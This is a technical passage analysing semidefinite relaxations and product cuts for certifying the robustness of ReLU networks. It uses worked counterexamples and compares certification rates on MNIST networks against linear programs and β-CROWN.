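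Observation 1, that the McCormick inequalities and the bounds above for pairs within a layer together imply all the others, is correct. For example, if an output z has lower bound l′, then (z − l′)(x − l) ≥ 0 becomes P[zx] ≥ lP[z] + l′(P[x] − l). The last term is never negative, so this implies P[zx] ≥ lP[z]. If the neuron can be inactive, l′ is zero and the two inequalities are the same.

**Observation 2** concerns pairs within a layer. Lan and colleagues state that the squared bound and the semidefinite condition imply the lower limit, lₖP[xⱼ] ≤ P[xⱼxₖ], and that the squared bound implies the diagonal part of the upper limit. They are right about the upper limit, but the lower limit is implied only for j = k, where P[x²] ≥ P[x]² ≥ lP[x]. For two different values with l = 0, the lower limit is P[xⱼxₖ] ≥ 0, and the earlier example with two variables between 0 and 1 allowed P[xy] = −0.1. Lan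 and colleagues leave the off-diagonal lower limits out of their program as redundant, although they are not.

In Observation 3, Lan and colleagues reject two families of product constraints. They claim that mⱼmₖ ≥ 0 is weaker than the semidefinite condition, and that TⱼTₖ ≥ 0 is weaker than the ReLU constraints combined with the triangle's upper line, where T is the slack under that line. Both claims hold when j = k, because the products are then squares. For different neurons, m₁m₂ fails the test above.

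P[T₁T₂] can also be negative. Suppose two neurons both compute max(x, 0) for the same input x between −1 and 1, so that T = x + 1 − 2z for each. The layer relaxation allows P[x] = 0, P[x²] = 1 and P[z₁z₂] = 3/16, with P[z] = P[z²] = P[xz] = 3/8 for each neuron. Then P[T₁T₂] = 2 − 3 + 3/4 = −1/4.

According to Observation 4, zⱼTₖ ≥ 0 tightens the relaxation only off the diagonal, because the ReLU equation implies the diagonal part. That implication also requires the squared bound on the output, because the ReLU equation only reduces zT to a multiple of z(U − z), as in the one-neuron calculation. The layer relaxation includes that bound, so the diagonal products are redundant.

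Lan and colleagues illustrate their cuts by plotting the feasible region for one neuron, z = max(x − 1, 0), over several input ranges. This example cannot show that the cuts add anything to the full layer relaxation. For x between 0 and 2, the ReLU equation gives P[xz] = P[z²] + P[z], so z(2 − x) ≥ 0 is equivalent to the squared bound P[z²] ≤ P[z]. The product x(1 − z) ≥ 0 also follows, because the squared bound gives P[xz] ≤ 2P[z] and the triangle's line gives 2P[z] ≤ P[x].

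With two neurons, the cuts do exclude something. Take the earlier pair, z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with ε = 1, and consider the matrix with these averages:

- P[x₁] = P[x₂] = P[x₁x₂] = 0 and P[x₁²] = P[x₂²] = 1;
- P[z₁] = P[z₂] = 0.2, P[z₁²] = P[z₂²] = 0.4 and P[z₁z₂] = 0.275;
- P[x₁z₁] = P[x₁z₂] = 0.15, P[x₂z₁] = 0.25 and P[x₂z₂] = −0.25.

It satisfies every constraint of the layer relaxation, including the triangle's line. But z₂(1 + x₂) averages −0.05 and z₂T₁ averages −0.5, so it violates an input–output cut and a cut from Observation 4.

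Cutting off a matrix may not improve the bound, because a different matrix may attain it. Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper proves only that the new bound is at least as tight as the old one, although the abstract calls the relaxation provably tighter. The evidence for strict improvement is experimental.

### The optimum for two neurons

For the same two neurons, Raghunathan and colleagues maximise z₁ + z₂. The basic relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.414, while the true maximum is 2. Only one matrix attains the relaxation's bound, and it can be derived from the steps of the proof.

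Write wⱼ = 2zⱼ − aⱼ, so that z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + (w₁ + w₂)/2. In this notation, the earlier proof combines P[x₁] ≤ 1 with

P[w₁] + P[w₂] ≤ √P[a₁²] + √P[a₂²] ≤ √(2P[a₁²] + 2P[a₂²]) = 2√(P[x₁²] + P[x₂²]) ≤ 2√2.

To reach the bound, every step must be an equality. So P[x₁] = P[x₁²] = 1, which means that x₁ does not vary. Also, P[x₂²] = 1 and P[a₁²] = P[a₂²], which forces P[x₁x₂] and hence P[x₂] to be zero. Finally, w₁ and w₂ must both be constant at √2. These conditions fix every entry of P. With c = (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207 and rows and columns in the order 1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, the matrix is

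(1, 1, 0, c, c)
(1, 1, 0, c, c)
(0, 0, 1, ½, −½)
(c, c, ½, c + ½, c)
(c, c, −½, c, c + ½)

It has rank two and describes two equally likely scenarios, both with x₁ = 1. When x₂ = 1, the true outputs are z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, but the relaxation gives about 1.707 and 0.707. When x₂ = −1, the two neurons swap values. In each scenario, one neuron's relaxed output lies below its pre-activation, so its m is −0.293, and the other neuron's m is 0.707.

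The same failure appears in Zhang's representation of neurons as vectors. The vector for x₁ lies along the unit vector e, the vector for x₂ is perpendicular to e, and the vectors for z₁ and z₂ lean away from e in opposite directions.

The two inputs and two neurons give 12 nonnegative quantities: 1 + x and 1 − x for each input, and z, 2 − z, m and T for each neuron. These have 78 products, counting squares. The 2022 cuts assume nonnegative inputs, but shifting each input by 1 makes them nonnegative without changing the products. The table shows the lowest average at the optimum for each kind of off-diagonal product.

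| Product | Lowest average at the optimum | Treatment by Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on two inputs | 0 | Add some |
| Input bound and z or 2 − z | 0 | Add three of the four |
| z₁z₂ | 1.207 | Drop as implied |
| z₁(2 − z₂) | 1.207 | Add |
| (2 − z₁)(2 − z₂) | 0.379 | Do not consider |
| z₁T₂ | 1.414 | Add |
| T₁T₂ | 1.373 | Reject as weaker |
| Input bound and T | 0 | Do not consider |
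| (2 − z₁)T₂ | 0.929 | Do not consider |
| m₁T₂ | 0.243 | Do not consider |
| z₁m₂ | 0.5 | Do not consider |
| (2 − z₁)m₂ | −0.086 | Do not consider |
| m₁m₂ | −0.207 | Reject as weaker |
| m₁(1 + x₂) | −0.293 | Do not consider |

Only five of the 78 products are negative, and all five involve m: m₁m₂, m₁(1 + x₂), m₂(1 − x₂), (2 − z₁)m₂ and (2 − z₂)m₁. Every cut that Lan and colleagues add holds at the optimum, as do the triangle's line and the squared output bounds, so their full relaxation still returns 2.414 for this network.

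Since the optimal matrix is unique and the set of allowed matrices is closed and bounded, adding any one of the five negative products must lower the bound. For m₁m₂, this contradicts Ma and Sojoudi's general conclusion, because m₁m₂ comes from multiplying the inequality z ≥ a by itself, as they do.

The pairwise slope inequality in Fazlyab and colleagues' program does not help here either. In terms of z and m, it is z₁m₂ + z₂m₁ ≥ 0, and the left side averages 1 at the optimum. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) treats it as two separate constraints, z₁m₂ ≥ 0 and z₂m₁ ≥ 0. Expanding the inequality gives only their sum, but in this example both also hold at the optimum, where each product averages 0.5.

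### How far the bound falls

Adding m₁m₂ ≥ 0 alone lowers the bound to about 2.31, as calculated earlier. The products of m with an input bound do better. With m₁(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 and m₂(1 − x₂) ≥ 0, the bound falls to √10 − 1, or about 2.162. Set g = √10/4 and h = 1 − 1/(2g). The proof is the identity

√10 − 1 − z₁ − z₂ = m₁(1 + x₂) + m₂(1 − x₂) + g(1 − x₁²) + gh²(1 − x₂²) − 2g(z₁m₁ + z₂m₂) + g(x₁ + m₁ + m₂ − 1/g)² + g(m₁ − m₂ + hx₂)².

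It holds for all real x₁, x₂, m₁ and m₂ when z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + m₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + m₂. On average, the new products make the first two terms nonnegative, the squared input bounds do the same for the next two, and the ReLU equations make the fifth term zero. The remaining terms are squares.

The relaxation attains this value. Let r and s be independent random signs, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half, and take

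x₁ = 0.897 + 0.441r,  x₂ = s,
m₁ = 0.184(1 − s) − 0.221r,  m₂ = 0.184(1 + s) − 0.221r.

Up to rounding, the averages of the products of these values give the optimal matrix. All 78 products are nonnegative at this matrix, so adding the other 76 as constraints would not lower the bound further. The two already added close about 61% of the gap between 2.414 and 2, which is the most that pairwise products can close here.

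These figures are for one small network with hand-picked weights. They show that both papers left out products that can matter, but not how much those products would tighten a bound on a trained network.

### When the program contains the products already

Brown and colleagues prove that multiplying existing linear inequalities does not strengthen their relaxation. This resembles Ma and Sojoudi's result, but Brown and colleagues' program contains more than the basic one. It turns each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable s for the room left in the inequality, includes the square of that equation, and requires every entry of the lifted matrix to be nonnegative.

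The slack equation and its square together force s to equal the room left in the inequality in every scenario, not only on average. The entry P[s₁s₂] is then the average product of the room left in the two inequalities, so requiring it to be nonnegative is equivalent to adding the product constraint. The semidefinite condition and the slack equations don't imply the product constraints without this sign requirement, which the basic relaxation lacks.

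At the other extreme, some programs do not represent products between different neurons. *SDP-CROWN* starts from a relaxation with a separate 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron, whose rows stand for 1, z and m. These matrices contain products of a neuron's own variables but have no entry for m₁m₂ or z₁z₂.

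## Adding the triangle relaxation's upper bound as a linear cut

The triangle's upper line, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), is linear in the neuron values, so it can be added to the semidefinite program without forming products. It adds one constraint per neuron, while the number of product cuts grows with the square of a layer's width. Batten and colleagues added the line in 2021, after observing that the basic relaxation can give looser bounds than a linear program.

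### Why the semidefinite program can lose to a linear one

The linear program applies the triangle to each neuron separately. The semidefinite program treats neurons jointly but enforces the ReLU equation only on average, so in the earlier example with l = −4 and u = 1, it allows an output of 1 at x = 0, where the triangle allows at most 0.8.

The basic relaxation does imply the line for some neurons. Let p = z/u, q = m/(−l) and r = u/(−l), where l and u bound the pre-activation a and m = z − a is the negative part. The triangle's line is then p + q ≤ 1, and

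For a ReLU with input a ∈ [l, u], where l < 0 < u, and output z, let p = z/u, q = (z − a)/(−l) and r = −u/l. The triangle relaxation's upper bound, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), is then equivalent to p + q ≤ 1. Whether adding it as a linear cut can tighten the semidefinite relaxation depends on the other constraints, through the identity 1 − p − q = [(1 − p − q)² + rs]/(1 + r) + (1 − r)p(1 − p) − 2pq, with s = (u − a)(a − l)/(−lu). The relaxation keeps the squared term nonnegative, the quadratic input bound gives s ≥ 0, and the ReLU constraint z(z − a) = 0 gives pq = 0. If the relaxation also includes z² ≤ uz, then p(1 − p) ≥ 0, so the cut is redundant when u ≤ −l. When u > −l, the coefficient 1 − r is negative, and the identity does not show whether the cut is redundant.

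The ReLU equation makes the average of pq zero. If l and u come from interval propagation, the program's squared bounds on the previous layer keep the average of s nonnegative, because the root-mean-square deviation of a weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the deviations. The term p(1 − p) is the squared bound on the neuron's output. So the right side is nonnegative on average whenever r ≤ 1 and the program includes this bound.

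This leaves the following neurons for which the cut can remove something:

- neurons whose interval reaches further above zero than below it, including those that are always active;
- neurons in the last hidden layer with r < 1, because the basic relaxation has no squared bounds on that layer's outputs;
- neurons whose bounds are tighter than interval propagation would give.

The last group can be large in a deep network, since verifiers usually compute bounds with something better than plain intervals.

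### One formula for three kinds of neuron

Batten and colleagues write the cut as

P[z] ≤ k(P[a] − l) + max(l, 0),  with k = (max(u, 0) − max(l, 0))/(u − l).

If l < 0 < u, the cut is the triangle's upper line. If u ≤ 0, the slope k is zero and the cut becomes P[z] ≤ 0. If l ≥ 0, the slope is 1 and the cut becomes P[z] ≤ P[a], which together with P[z] ≥ P[a] gives P[z] = P[a].

Their first proposition is that the combined program is at least as tight as both the basic relaxation and the linear program. It is at least as tight as the basic relaxation because adding a constraint never worsens the bound.

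For the second half, let P be any feasible matrix of the combined program. Its first row holds the averages of the neuron values. These averages satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and the upper line, and the squared input bounds keep each input average between its limits. They are therefore a feasible point of the linear program with the same objective value, so the linear program's minimum cannot be higher than the combined program's.

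Some versions of the linear program also include the constraints l ≤ a ≤ u. For a neuron that can switch, the triangle already implies both, since the upper line gives a ≥ l when combined with z ≥ 0 and a ≤ u when combined with z ≥ a. For a neuron that cannot switch, both hold at least when the bounds come from interval propagation, because the average of every neuron in the previous layer stays within its own bounds.

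The combined program can also give a tighter bound than either the linear program or the basic relaxation alone. Suppose we add a third neuron, z₃ = max(x₃, 0), to the earlier pair with ε = 1, where x₃ is a separate input between −4 and 1. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ + z₃ is 3. The linear program is exact on the third neuron but loose on the pair, and it gives 3 + 1 = 4. The basic relaxation gives about 2.414 + 1.042 = 3.456. Adding the cut lowers this to about 2.414 + 1 = 3.414. The cut makes the bound on the third neuron exact but doesn't change the bound on the pair, because the matrix that attains 2.414 already satisfies the cut.

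### What the one-neuron figure assumes

Batten and colleagues motivate the cut by plotting one neuron on three intervals: −4 to 1, where the neuron switches; −4 to 0, where it is always inactive; and 0 to 1, where it is always active. The semidefinite region is too large on all three.

On the second interval, the need for the linear cut depends on which squared bounds the program contains. The basic relaxation includes them for the inputs and every hidden layer except the last. A network with one neuron has one hidden layer, so the relaxation in the figure bounds the input x but not the output z. For an inactive neuron in an earlier layer, the squared bound on the output already makes the relaxation exact, so no linear cut is needed. Lan and colleagues also include squared bounds on the last hidden layer, which removes the need for the cut there too.

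For the always-active neuron, bounding the output does not help. At x = 0.25, the program allows z = 0.375, although the true output is 0.25. This value comes from a distribution in which x is 0.5 with probability 0.75 and −0.5 otherwise, and z is correspondingly 0.5 or 0. Both x and z satisfy their squared bounds on average, so the bounds do not rule it out. Adding the cut fixes this, as does the equation z = a, which Fazlyab and colleagues already allowed for such neurons.

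### Deleting inactive neurons

An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the network's output, so the solver can drop its row and column from P (Batten et al., Proposition 2). P has 1 + n₀ + n₁ + … rows, where nᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i. After the deletion, nᵢ counts only the neurons that are active or can switch.

They derive this from the cut, which sets P[z] to zero. In the middle of the network, that is not quite enough, because the next layer's ReLU equations contain products of z with other neurons, and the averages of those products can be nonzero even when P[z] = 0. The squared bound, P[z²] ≤ 0, fixes this by making z's whole row of the moment matrix zero. In the last hidden layer, no later equation uses z, so the proof needs only P[z] = 0.

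In most layers, one could delete the same neurons from the basic relaxation without loss. In the last hidden layer, deletion also tightens the basic relaxation, because it removes outputs that the program would otherwise allow to be positive. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that pruning the network before applying the 2018 program would use the cut implicitly, but note that earlier work had not done this.

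The saving depends on the radius ε. When ε is small, many neurons cannot switch between active and inactive, and the always-inactive ones drop out of the matrix. The always-active ones stay. Each is a linear function of the previous layer, so a solver could substitute them out too, but the layer after them would then depend directly on the layer before them, which would interfere with the split described below.

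### One matrix for each pair of adjacent layers

For a network with two hidden layers, P holds the pairwise products of the entries of (1, x₀, x₁, x₂). Apart from the semidefinite condition, no constraint or term of the objective uses a product of an entry of x₀ with an entry of x₂.

The layer relaxation leaves out the products between x₀ and x₂. It uses two positive semidefinite matrices, P₀ for (1, x₀, x₁) and P₁ for (1, x₁, x₂). Both contain the averages of x₁ and the products within x₁, and the program requires these shared entries to be equal. Deeper networks have one such matrix for every pair of adjacent layers.

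The third proposition states that this split does not change the optimum. The blocks of a positive semidefinite P are positive semidefinite and agree where they overlap, so any feasible P gives a feasible P₀ and P₁. Conversely, suppose P₀ and P₁ satisfy the layer relaxation. Treat P₀ as the matrix of average products of a Gaussian vector (x₀, x₁), and P₁ as that of a Gaussian vector (x₁, x₂). Since the matrices agree on x₁, that layer has the same distribution in both. Draw x₀ and x₁ from the first distribution, then x₂ from the second given x₁. The average products of all three layers form a positive semidefinite matrix that contains P₀ and P₁ as blocks, so it is a feasible P with the same objective. Repeating the last step extends the argument to more layers.

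The specified entries of a matrix define a graph with one point for each row and an edge between two points if the entry for that pair is specified. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has an edge between two points that are not neighbours on the cycle. Grone and colleagues proved in 1984 that, if the graph is chordal, the unspecified entries can be filled in to make the matrix positive semidefinite exactly when the block for every maximal clique is positive semidefinite. A maximal clique is a set of mutually joined points to which no other point can be added. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) reviews the theory.

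Zheng and colleagues give a small example:

(2, 1, ?)
(1, ½, 1)
(?, 1, 2)

Both 2 × 2 blocks on the diagonal are positive semidefinite. The full matrix is not positive semidefinite with 0 in the unknown corner, but it is with 2. The Gaussian construction also gives 2, as 1 × 1 ÷ ½.

The layers of an ordinary feedforward network form a chain, which is chordal because it has no cycles, and its maximal cliques are the pairs of adjacent layers. If the first layer also fed directly into the fourth, the four layers would form a cycle without a chord, and splitting the full matrix into one matrix per connected pair would no longer be guaranteed to be exact. Adding product cuts that join distant layers also removes the guarantee, because the layer relaxation has no entries for those products.

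The split adds equations. A shared layer of 100 neurons has 100 averages and 5,050 distinct products, so each pair of neighbouring matrices needs 5,150 consistency equations. The test network 6×100 has five hidden layers of 100 neurons, since Lan and colleagues explain that the first number in such names includes the output layer. With 784 input pixels, its full matrix is 1,285 × 1,285. Before any deletion, the layer relaxation replaces this matrix with one of 885 × 885 and four of 201 × 201, linked by 20,600 equations. The number of distinct entries falls by only 43% because the pixels keep the first matrix large.

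The theorem would also allow a finer split, with a separate matrix for each pixel containing 1, that pixel and the first hidden layer, because none of the constraints uses a product of two different pixels. With 64 neurons in that layer, this replaces one 849 × 849 matrix with 784 matrices of size 66 × 66, but it takes about 1.7 million equations to make their copies of the shared block equal. Batten and colleagues used a routine from the SparseCoLO package to balance matrix size against the number of equations. Product cuts on pairs of pixels would rule out a split by pixel.

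### Keeping only the averages consistent

Batten and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation because it drops most of the consistency equations. Neighbouring matrices must still agree on the average of each shared neuron, but not on the products within the shared layer. For the 6×100 network, this leaves 400 of the 20,600 equations.

The proof that the layer relaxation is at least as tight as the linear program still works, because it uses only the averages, which still agree. The proof that it is at least as tight as the basic relaxation fails, because a shared layer can now have one set of variances and correlations as the output of the first matrix and another as the input of the second. If the first matrix limits how large two neurons can be at the same time, that limit doesn't carry over to the second. Like the linear program, this version passes only averages from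 one matrix to the next, so it gains from the semidefinite condition only within each pair of layers. A network with one hidden layer has a single matrix, so the two versions are identical.

### Results on MNIST

Batten and colleagues tested eight fully connected networks on the first 100 MNIST test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified. They computed bounds with symbolic interval propagation, which tracks linear expressions in the inputs and so gives narrower intervals than plain interval propagation. The commercial solver MOSEK solved every program on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory, and the times below are solver time per image. A projected gradient descent attack gives an upper limit on the share of images that any sound method could certify.

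The first network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and was not trained against attacks. At radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the basic relaxation certified fewer images than the linear program and took longer. The relaxation with the cut certified more images than either across the tested range of 0.01 to 0.05, and was about a hundred times faster than the basic relaxation. Zheng and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original paper, reproduce these times and attribute the speedup to the use of sparsity, while the original paper attributes it to the layer split and the deletion of inactive neurons together.

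The other seven networks come from earlier studies. MLP-Adv, which Raghunathan and colleagues trained against attacks, has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. MLP-LP and MLP-SDP each have one hidden layer of 500 neurons and were trained to make a linear or semidefinite certificate succeed.

| Network | Radius | Attack fails | Linear program | Basic semidefinite | Cheaper version | Layer relaxation |
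|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94% | 65% | 82% (3,974 s) | 72% (81 s) | 91% (160 s) |
| MLP-LP | 0.1 | 80% | 79% | 80% (2,453 s) | same as layer | 80% (12 s) |
| MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 84% | 35% | 80% (17,726 s) | same as layer | 84% (3,392 s) |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 91% | 21% | – (2,456 s) | 24% (31 s) | 75% (545 s) |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 86% | 18% | – (2,386 s) | 18% (39 s) | 35% (470 s) |
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 96% | 30% | – (16,030 s) | 33% (89 s) | 92% (2,133 s) |
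| 9×200 | 0.015 | 91% | 27% | – (19,698 s) | 27% (131 s) | 42% (1,874 s) |

The percentages for the basic relaxation come from Raghunathan and colleagues (2018). Batten and colleagues measured its times themselves, averaging over three images. A dash means no percentage was published.

On 6×200, the layer relaxation comes within four points of the upper limit set by the attack, while the linear program is 66 points short. On the four deep networks, the faster version runs 12 to 24 times as fast as the layer relaxation but certifies at most three points more than the linear program. So nearly all of the layer relaxation's advantage over the linear program on these networks depends on passing products from one matrix to the next. On MLP-Adv, the faster version certifies fewer images than the basic relaxation.

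The certified fraction still falls with depth, to 35% and 42% on the two nine-layer networks. This is less than half the fraction of inputs on which the attack fails. Linear programs with cuts that each involve several neurons certified more on both networks, up to 38.4% and 52.8%.

The reported speedup of one order of magnitude is an average over networks with very different speedups. The layer relaxation was about 200 times faster than the basic one on MLP-LP, 4.5 times faster on 6×100 and 10.5 times faster on 9×200.

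The table does not isolate the effect of the cut. The basic relaxation has no certified fraction for the four deep networks, and its 2018 results for the other three used plain interval bounds. Lan and colleagues later ran the layer relaxation with plain interval bounds too. It certified 80% on both MLP-Adv and MLP-SDP, against 82% and 80% for the basic relaxation. The two-point deficit on MLP-Adv does not contradict the first proposition, because the 2018 study used 1,000 images and this one used 100. But the 80% results suggest that the improvements to 91% and 84% came from the narrower bounds. The same change of bounds raised the certified fraction from 60% to 75% on 6×100 and from 22% to 35% on 9×100. The clearest evidence for the cut is therefore the network with 64 neurons per layer, for which Batten and colleagues ran both programs themselves.

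The times also depend on the implementation. In the runs by Lan and colleagues, which did not use SparseCoLO, the layer relaxation took 1,900 seconds per image on 6×100 and 7,119 on 9×100. The basic relaxation took 6,760 and 11,899 seconds on the same machine, so the speedup on 9×100 fell from about 5 times to 1.7.

These results date from 2021 and cover networks with at most 1,600 hidden neurons. Later work has built tighter programs on the layer relaxation. Lan and colleagues add product cuts, and *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, adds a nonlinear constraint and handles it by solving a series of layer-based programs. *SDP-CROWN* combines linear and semidefinite relaxations in the opposite direction. It derives a linear bound from a semidefinite program and uses it inside a fast linear verifier, which adds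 one parameter per layer.

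## Adding a chosen fraction of the product cuts, layer by layer

In the layer relaxation of Batten and colleagues, the matrix for two adjacent layers already has an entry for the product of any neuron in one layer with any neuron in the other, so a product cut on such a pair adds a constraint but no new variable. Because there are many such pairs, Lan and colleagues' 2022 method, layer RLT-SDP, adds the cuts in batches, starting with the ones they expect to matter most, and stops once the bound is good enough.

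### Which cuts go in

For a neuron x in one layer with bounds l and u, and an output z in the next layer that can be zero and is at most u′, the method adds three of the four McCormick inequalities, omitting (u − x)(u′ − z) ≥ 0. Two of the cuts are lP[z] ≤ P[xz] ≤ uP[z], which keep the average of x, weighted by z, between l and u. The relaxation already keeps the plain average of x between these bounds, but without the cuts x can still fall outside them in scenarios where z is large. The third cut, (x − l)(u′ − z) ≥ 0, enforces the lower bound on x with weight u′ − z, so it acts in scenarios where z is small.

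The full program in the paper also contains cuts on pairs of outputs in the same layer and, for the first layer, cuts on pairs of network inputs. The algorithm that Lan and colleagues run leaves out both. They omit the output pairs because they have no way to rank them. No single weight links two outputs, as one does for each input and output. The paper does not try ranking output pairs by the dot product of the two neurons' weight rows, which indicates how strongly their pre-activations move together. The experiments therefore measure only input–output cuts, even in the runs with 100% of the cuts.

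Leaving out the input pairs has a side benefit, which is that a solver could still split the first matrix by pixel.

### Ranking by weight

For each neuron in a layer, the algorithm sorts the previous layer's neurons by the absolute value of the connecting weight. It then adds the three cuts for each neuron in the top fraction p of that list, rounded down to a whole number of neurons. With two layers of 100 neurons and p = 0.2, each output gets cuts with 20 inputs, for a total of 6,000 cuts instead of 30,000. The order depends only on the network, so it is the same for every image, and computing it takes almost no time.

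The argument for this order comes from the ReLU equation. Lan and colleagues illustrate it with one neuron and two inputs between 0 and 1,

z = max(0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, 0).

Here the ReLU equation is P[z²] = 0.5P[x₁z] − P[x₂z] + 0.1P[z]. An error in P[x₂z] changes P[z²] twice as much as an equal error in P[x₁z], so the cuts on x₂ should be added first. Lan and colleagues plot the feasible region and report that the cuts on x₂ alone bring it close to the region with all the cuts.

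Another test of the rule is to fix the averages of x₁ and x₂ and find the largest average z the relaxation allows. The last column of the table gives the largest average output over all mixtures of real inputs with those averages, which is the tightest bound any convex relaxation could give.

| Averages of x₁ and x₂ | No cuts | Cuts on x₁ | Cuts on x₂ | Both | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
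| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.312 | 0.282 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.150 |

The rule works in the first row, where the cuts on x₂ tighten the bound more than those on x₁, and adding the cuts on x₁ as well gains nothing. It fails in the second row, where the cuts on x₂ do not change the bound, while the cuts on x₁, which the rule would add last, close 93% of the gap.

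The second row is easy to check. Write z for P[z] and t² for the variance of z. The squared bound on x₂ limits its variance to 3/16, so the semidefinite condition gives P[x₂z] ≥ 0.75z − (√3/4)t. The cut on x₁ gives P[x₁z] ≤ z. Putting both into the ReLU equation,

z² + t² ≤ 0.1z + 0.5z − 0.75z + (√3/4)t,

so z² + 0.15z ≤ (√3/4)t − t² ≤ 3/64, and z is at most 0.154. Without cuts, the solution with z = 0.213 has P[x₁z] = 0.284, which is above the limit of 0.213, but P[x₂z] = 0.036, which is within its limits. The weight tells us how much a violation would matter. It does not tell us whether there is one.

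The pattern holds at other points. If each average is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, there are nine combinations, and the triangle's upper line is already exact at three of them. At the other six, the cuts on x₁ always lower the bound, while the cuts on x₂ lower it only at the three where the averages sum to less than 1. Over all nine, the cuts on x₁ remove 51% of the total excess above the best possible value, and the cuts on x₂ remove 23%. By this measure, the reverse order is better on the paper's example.

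This example has only one neuron with two inputs, so it provides little evidence about trained networks. But the rule has a more general weakness because it ignores the width of an input's interval. If we measure an input in units twice as large, its values halve and its weight doubles. The input then moves up the ranking, even though the network computes the same function and the cuts have the same strength. Multiplying each weight by the width u − l would remove this dependence on units.

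Lan and colleagues do not compare their order with a random one, or with adding whichever cuts the current solution violates, as solvers for other quadratic problems do. Adding the violated cuts would have included the useful ones in both rows of the table, but it requires solving the program once before choosing.

### Raising the fraction until the certificate succeeds

The algorithm takes an increasing list of fractions and a limit on the number of steps. At each step it solves the whole program with the current fraction of cuts. If the bound is still negative and steps remain, it moves to the next fraction.

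The bound cannot get worse from one step to the next, because each step adds cuts in a fixed order and keeps all the earlier ones. Every cut is valid, so the certificate is sound at whichever step the algorithm stops. Both properties hold for any fixed ranking, even if it orders the cuts poorly.

A step may also bring no gain. Each step requires solving a new, larger program, so an image that remains uncertified at every fraction takes the combined time of all the solves.

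### Random networks: the first fifth of the cuts

The first experiment in the 2022 paper used small random networks with two inputs and two outputs. Four had 4, 6, 8 or 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons each. The other four had three layers, with 10, 15, 50 or 100 neurons per hidden layer. Lan and colleagues computed a region guaranteed to contain every output, adding from 0 to 100% of the product cuts in steps of 10%. They compared the region's size and the solver time with those of the layer relaxation without cuts.

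Adding more cuts always made the region smaller. The layer relaxation got looser with depth, and the cuts recovered more of the lost tightness in deeper networks. The first 20% of the cuts gave most of the improvement, while each further batch added less tightness and more time. Results were similar across network widths. The authors conclude that 20% could be enough in practice.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ranking works. The cuts overlap, so any fifth of them might give most of the gain. The number of inputs used per neuron is also rounded down, so in a network with two inputs, the first layer gets no cuts until the fraction reaches 50%. In the 15-neuron layers, 20% means three inputs per neuron. The early gain must therefore come from the later layers, which fits the finding that deeper networks benefit more.

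### MNIST

For the second experiment, Lan and colleagues ran the algorithm on the first 100 MNIST test images with fractions of 10% and 20% and at most two steps. The networks include five that Batten and colleagues had tested at the same radii and two with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, named 8×1024-0.1 and 8×1024-0.3 after their radii.

The experiments used either plain interval bounds for the hidden neurons or the narrower bounds from symbolic interval propagation. The times are solver times per image with plain interval bounds, estimated from five images.

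The last column of the table shows results for β-CROWN, introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (2021). It propagates linear bounds through the network on a GPU, splits uncertain neurons into an active and an inactive case, and enforces each split with an extra multiplier. The figures come from Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, who reran the method on the first 100 images in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023).

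| Network | Attack fails | No cuts, interval bounds | No cuts, symbolic bounds | Cuts, interval bounds | Cuts, symbolic bounds | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94% | 80% (2,164 s) | 91% | 88% (3,622 s) | 94% | 88% (8 s) |
| MLP-LP | 80% | 80% (145 s) | 80% | 80% (159 s) | 80% | 80% (0.1 s) |
| MLP-SDP | 84% | 80% (4,373 s) | 84% | 84% (11,141 s) | 84% | 76% (65 s) |
| 6×100 | 91% | 60% (1,900 s) | 75% | 82% (3,297 s) | 90% | 78% (238 s) |
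| 9×100 | 86% | 22% (7,119 s) | 35% | 56% (10,800 s) | 70% | 69% (461 s) |
| 8×1024-0.1 | 89% | – (2,932 s) | – | 82% (5,883 s) | – | – |
| 8×1024-0.3 | 26% | – (469 s) | – | 26% (761 s) | – | – |

With interval bounds, the cuts raise the certified fraction from 60% to 82% on the 6×100 network, with 74% more solver time, and from 22% to 56% on the 9×100 network, with 52% more. The programs with and without the cuts ran on the same machine with the same solver and starting bounds. These results provide the evidence on trained networks that Ma and Sojoudi lacked when they argued against product cuts.

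The extra time includes repeated solves, because an image that fails with 10% of the cuts is solved again with 20%. On MLP-LP, the cuts add only 10% to the time, but they cannot certify more images because the layer relaxation already reaches the limit set by the attack. On MLP-SDP, they certify four more images but take two and a half times as long. Since the sequence starts at 10%, the method also adds cuts for images that the layer relaxation could certify alone. Starting at zero would avoid this but add one more solve for the harder images.

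### Cuts against better starting bounds

Narrower starting bounds are the obvious alternative to cuts. They add no constraints to the program and may shrink it by showing that more neurons are inactive.

On 6×100, cuts alone certify 82%, against 75% for symbolic bounds alone. On 9×100 the difference is larger, 56% against 35%. On the two shallower networks with room to improve, cuts have no advantage. Symbolic bounds do better on MLP-Adv (91% against 88%), and each alone reaches the limit of 84% on MLP-SDP. It therefore makes sense to improve the bounds first when running the layer relaxation, and to consider cuts if the network is deep.

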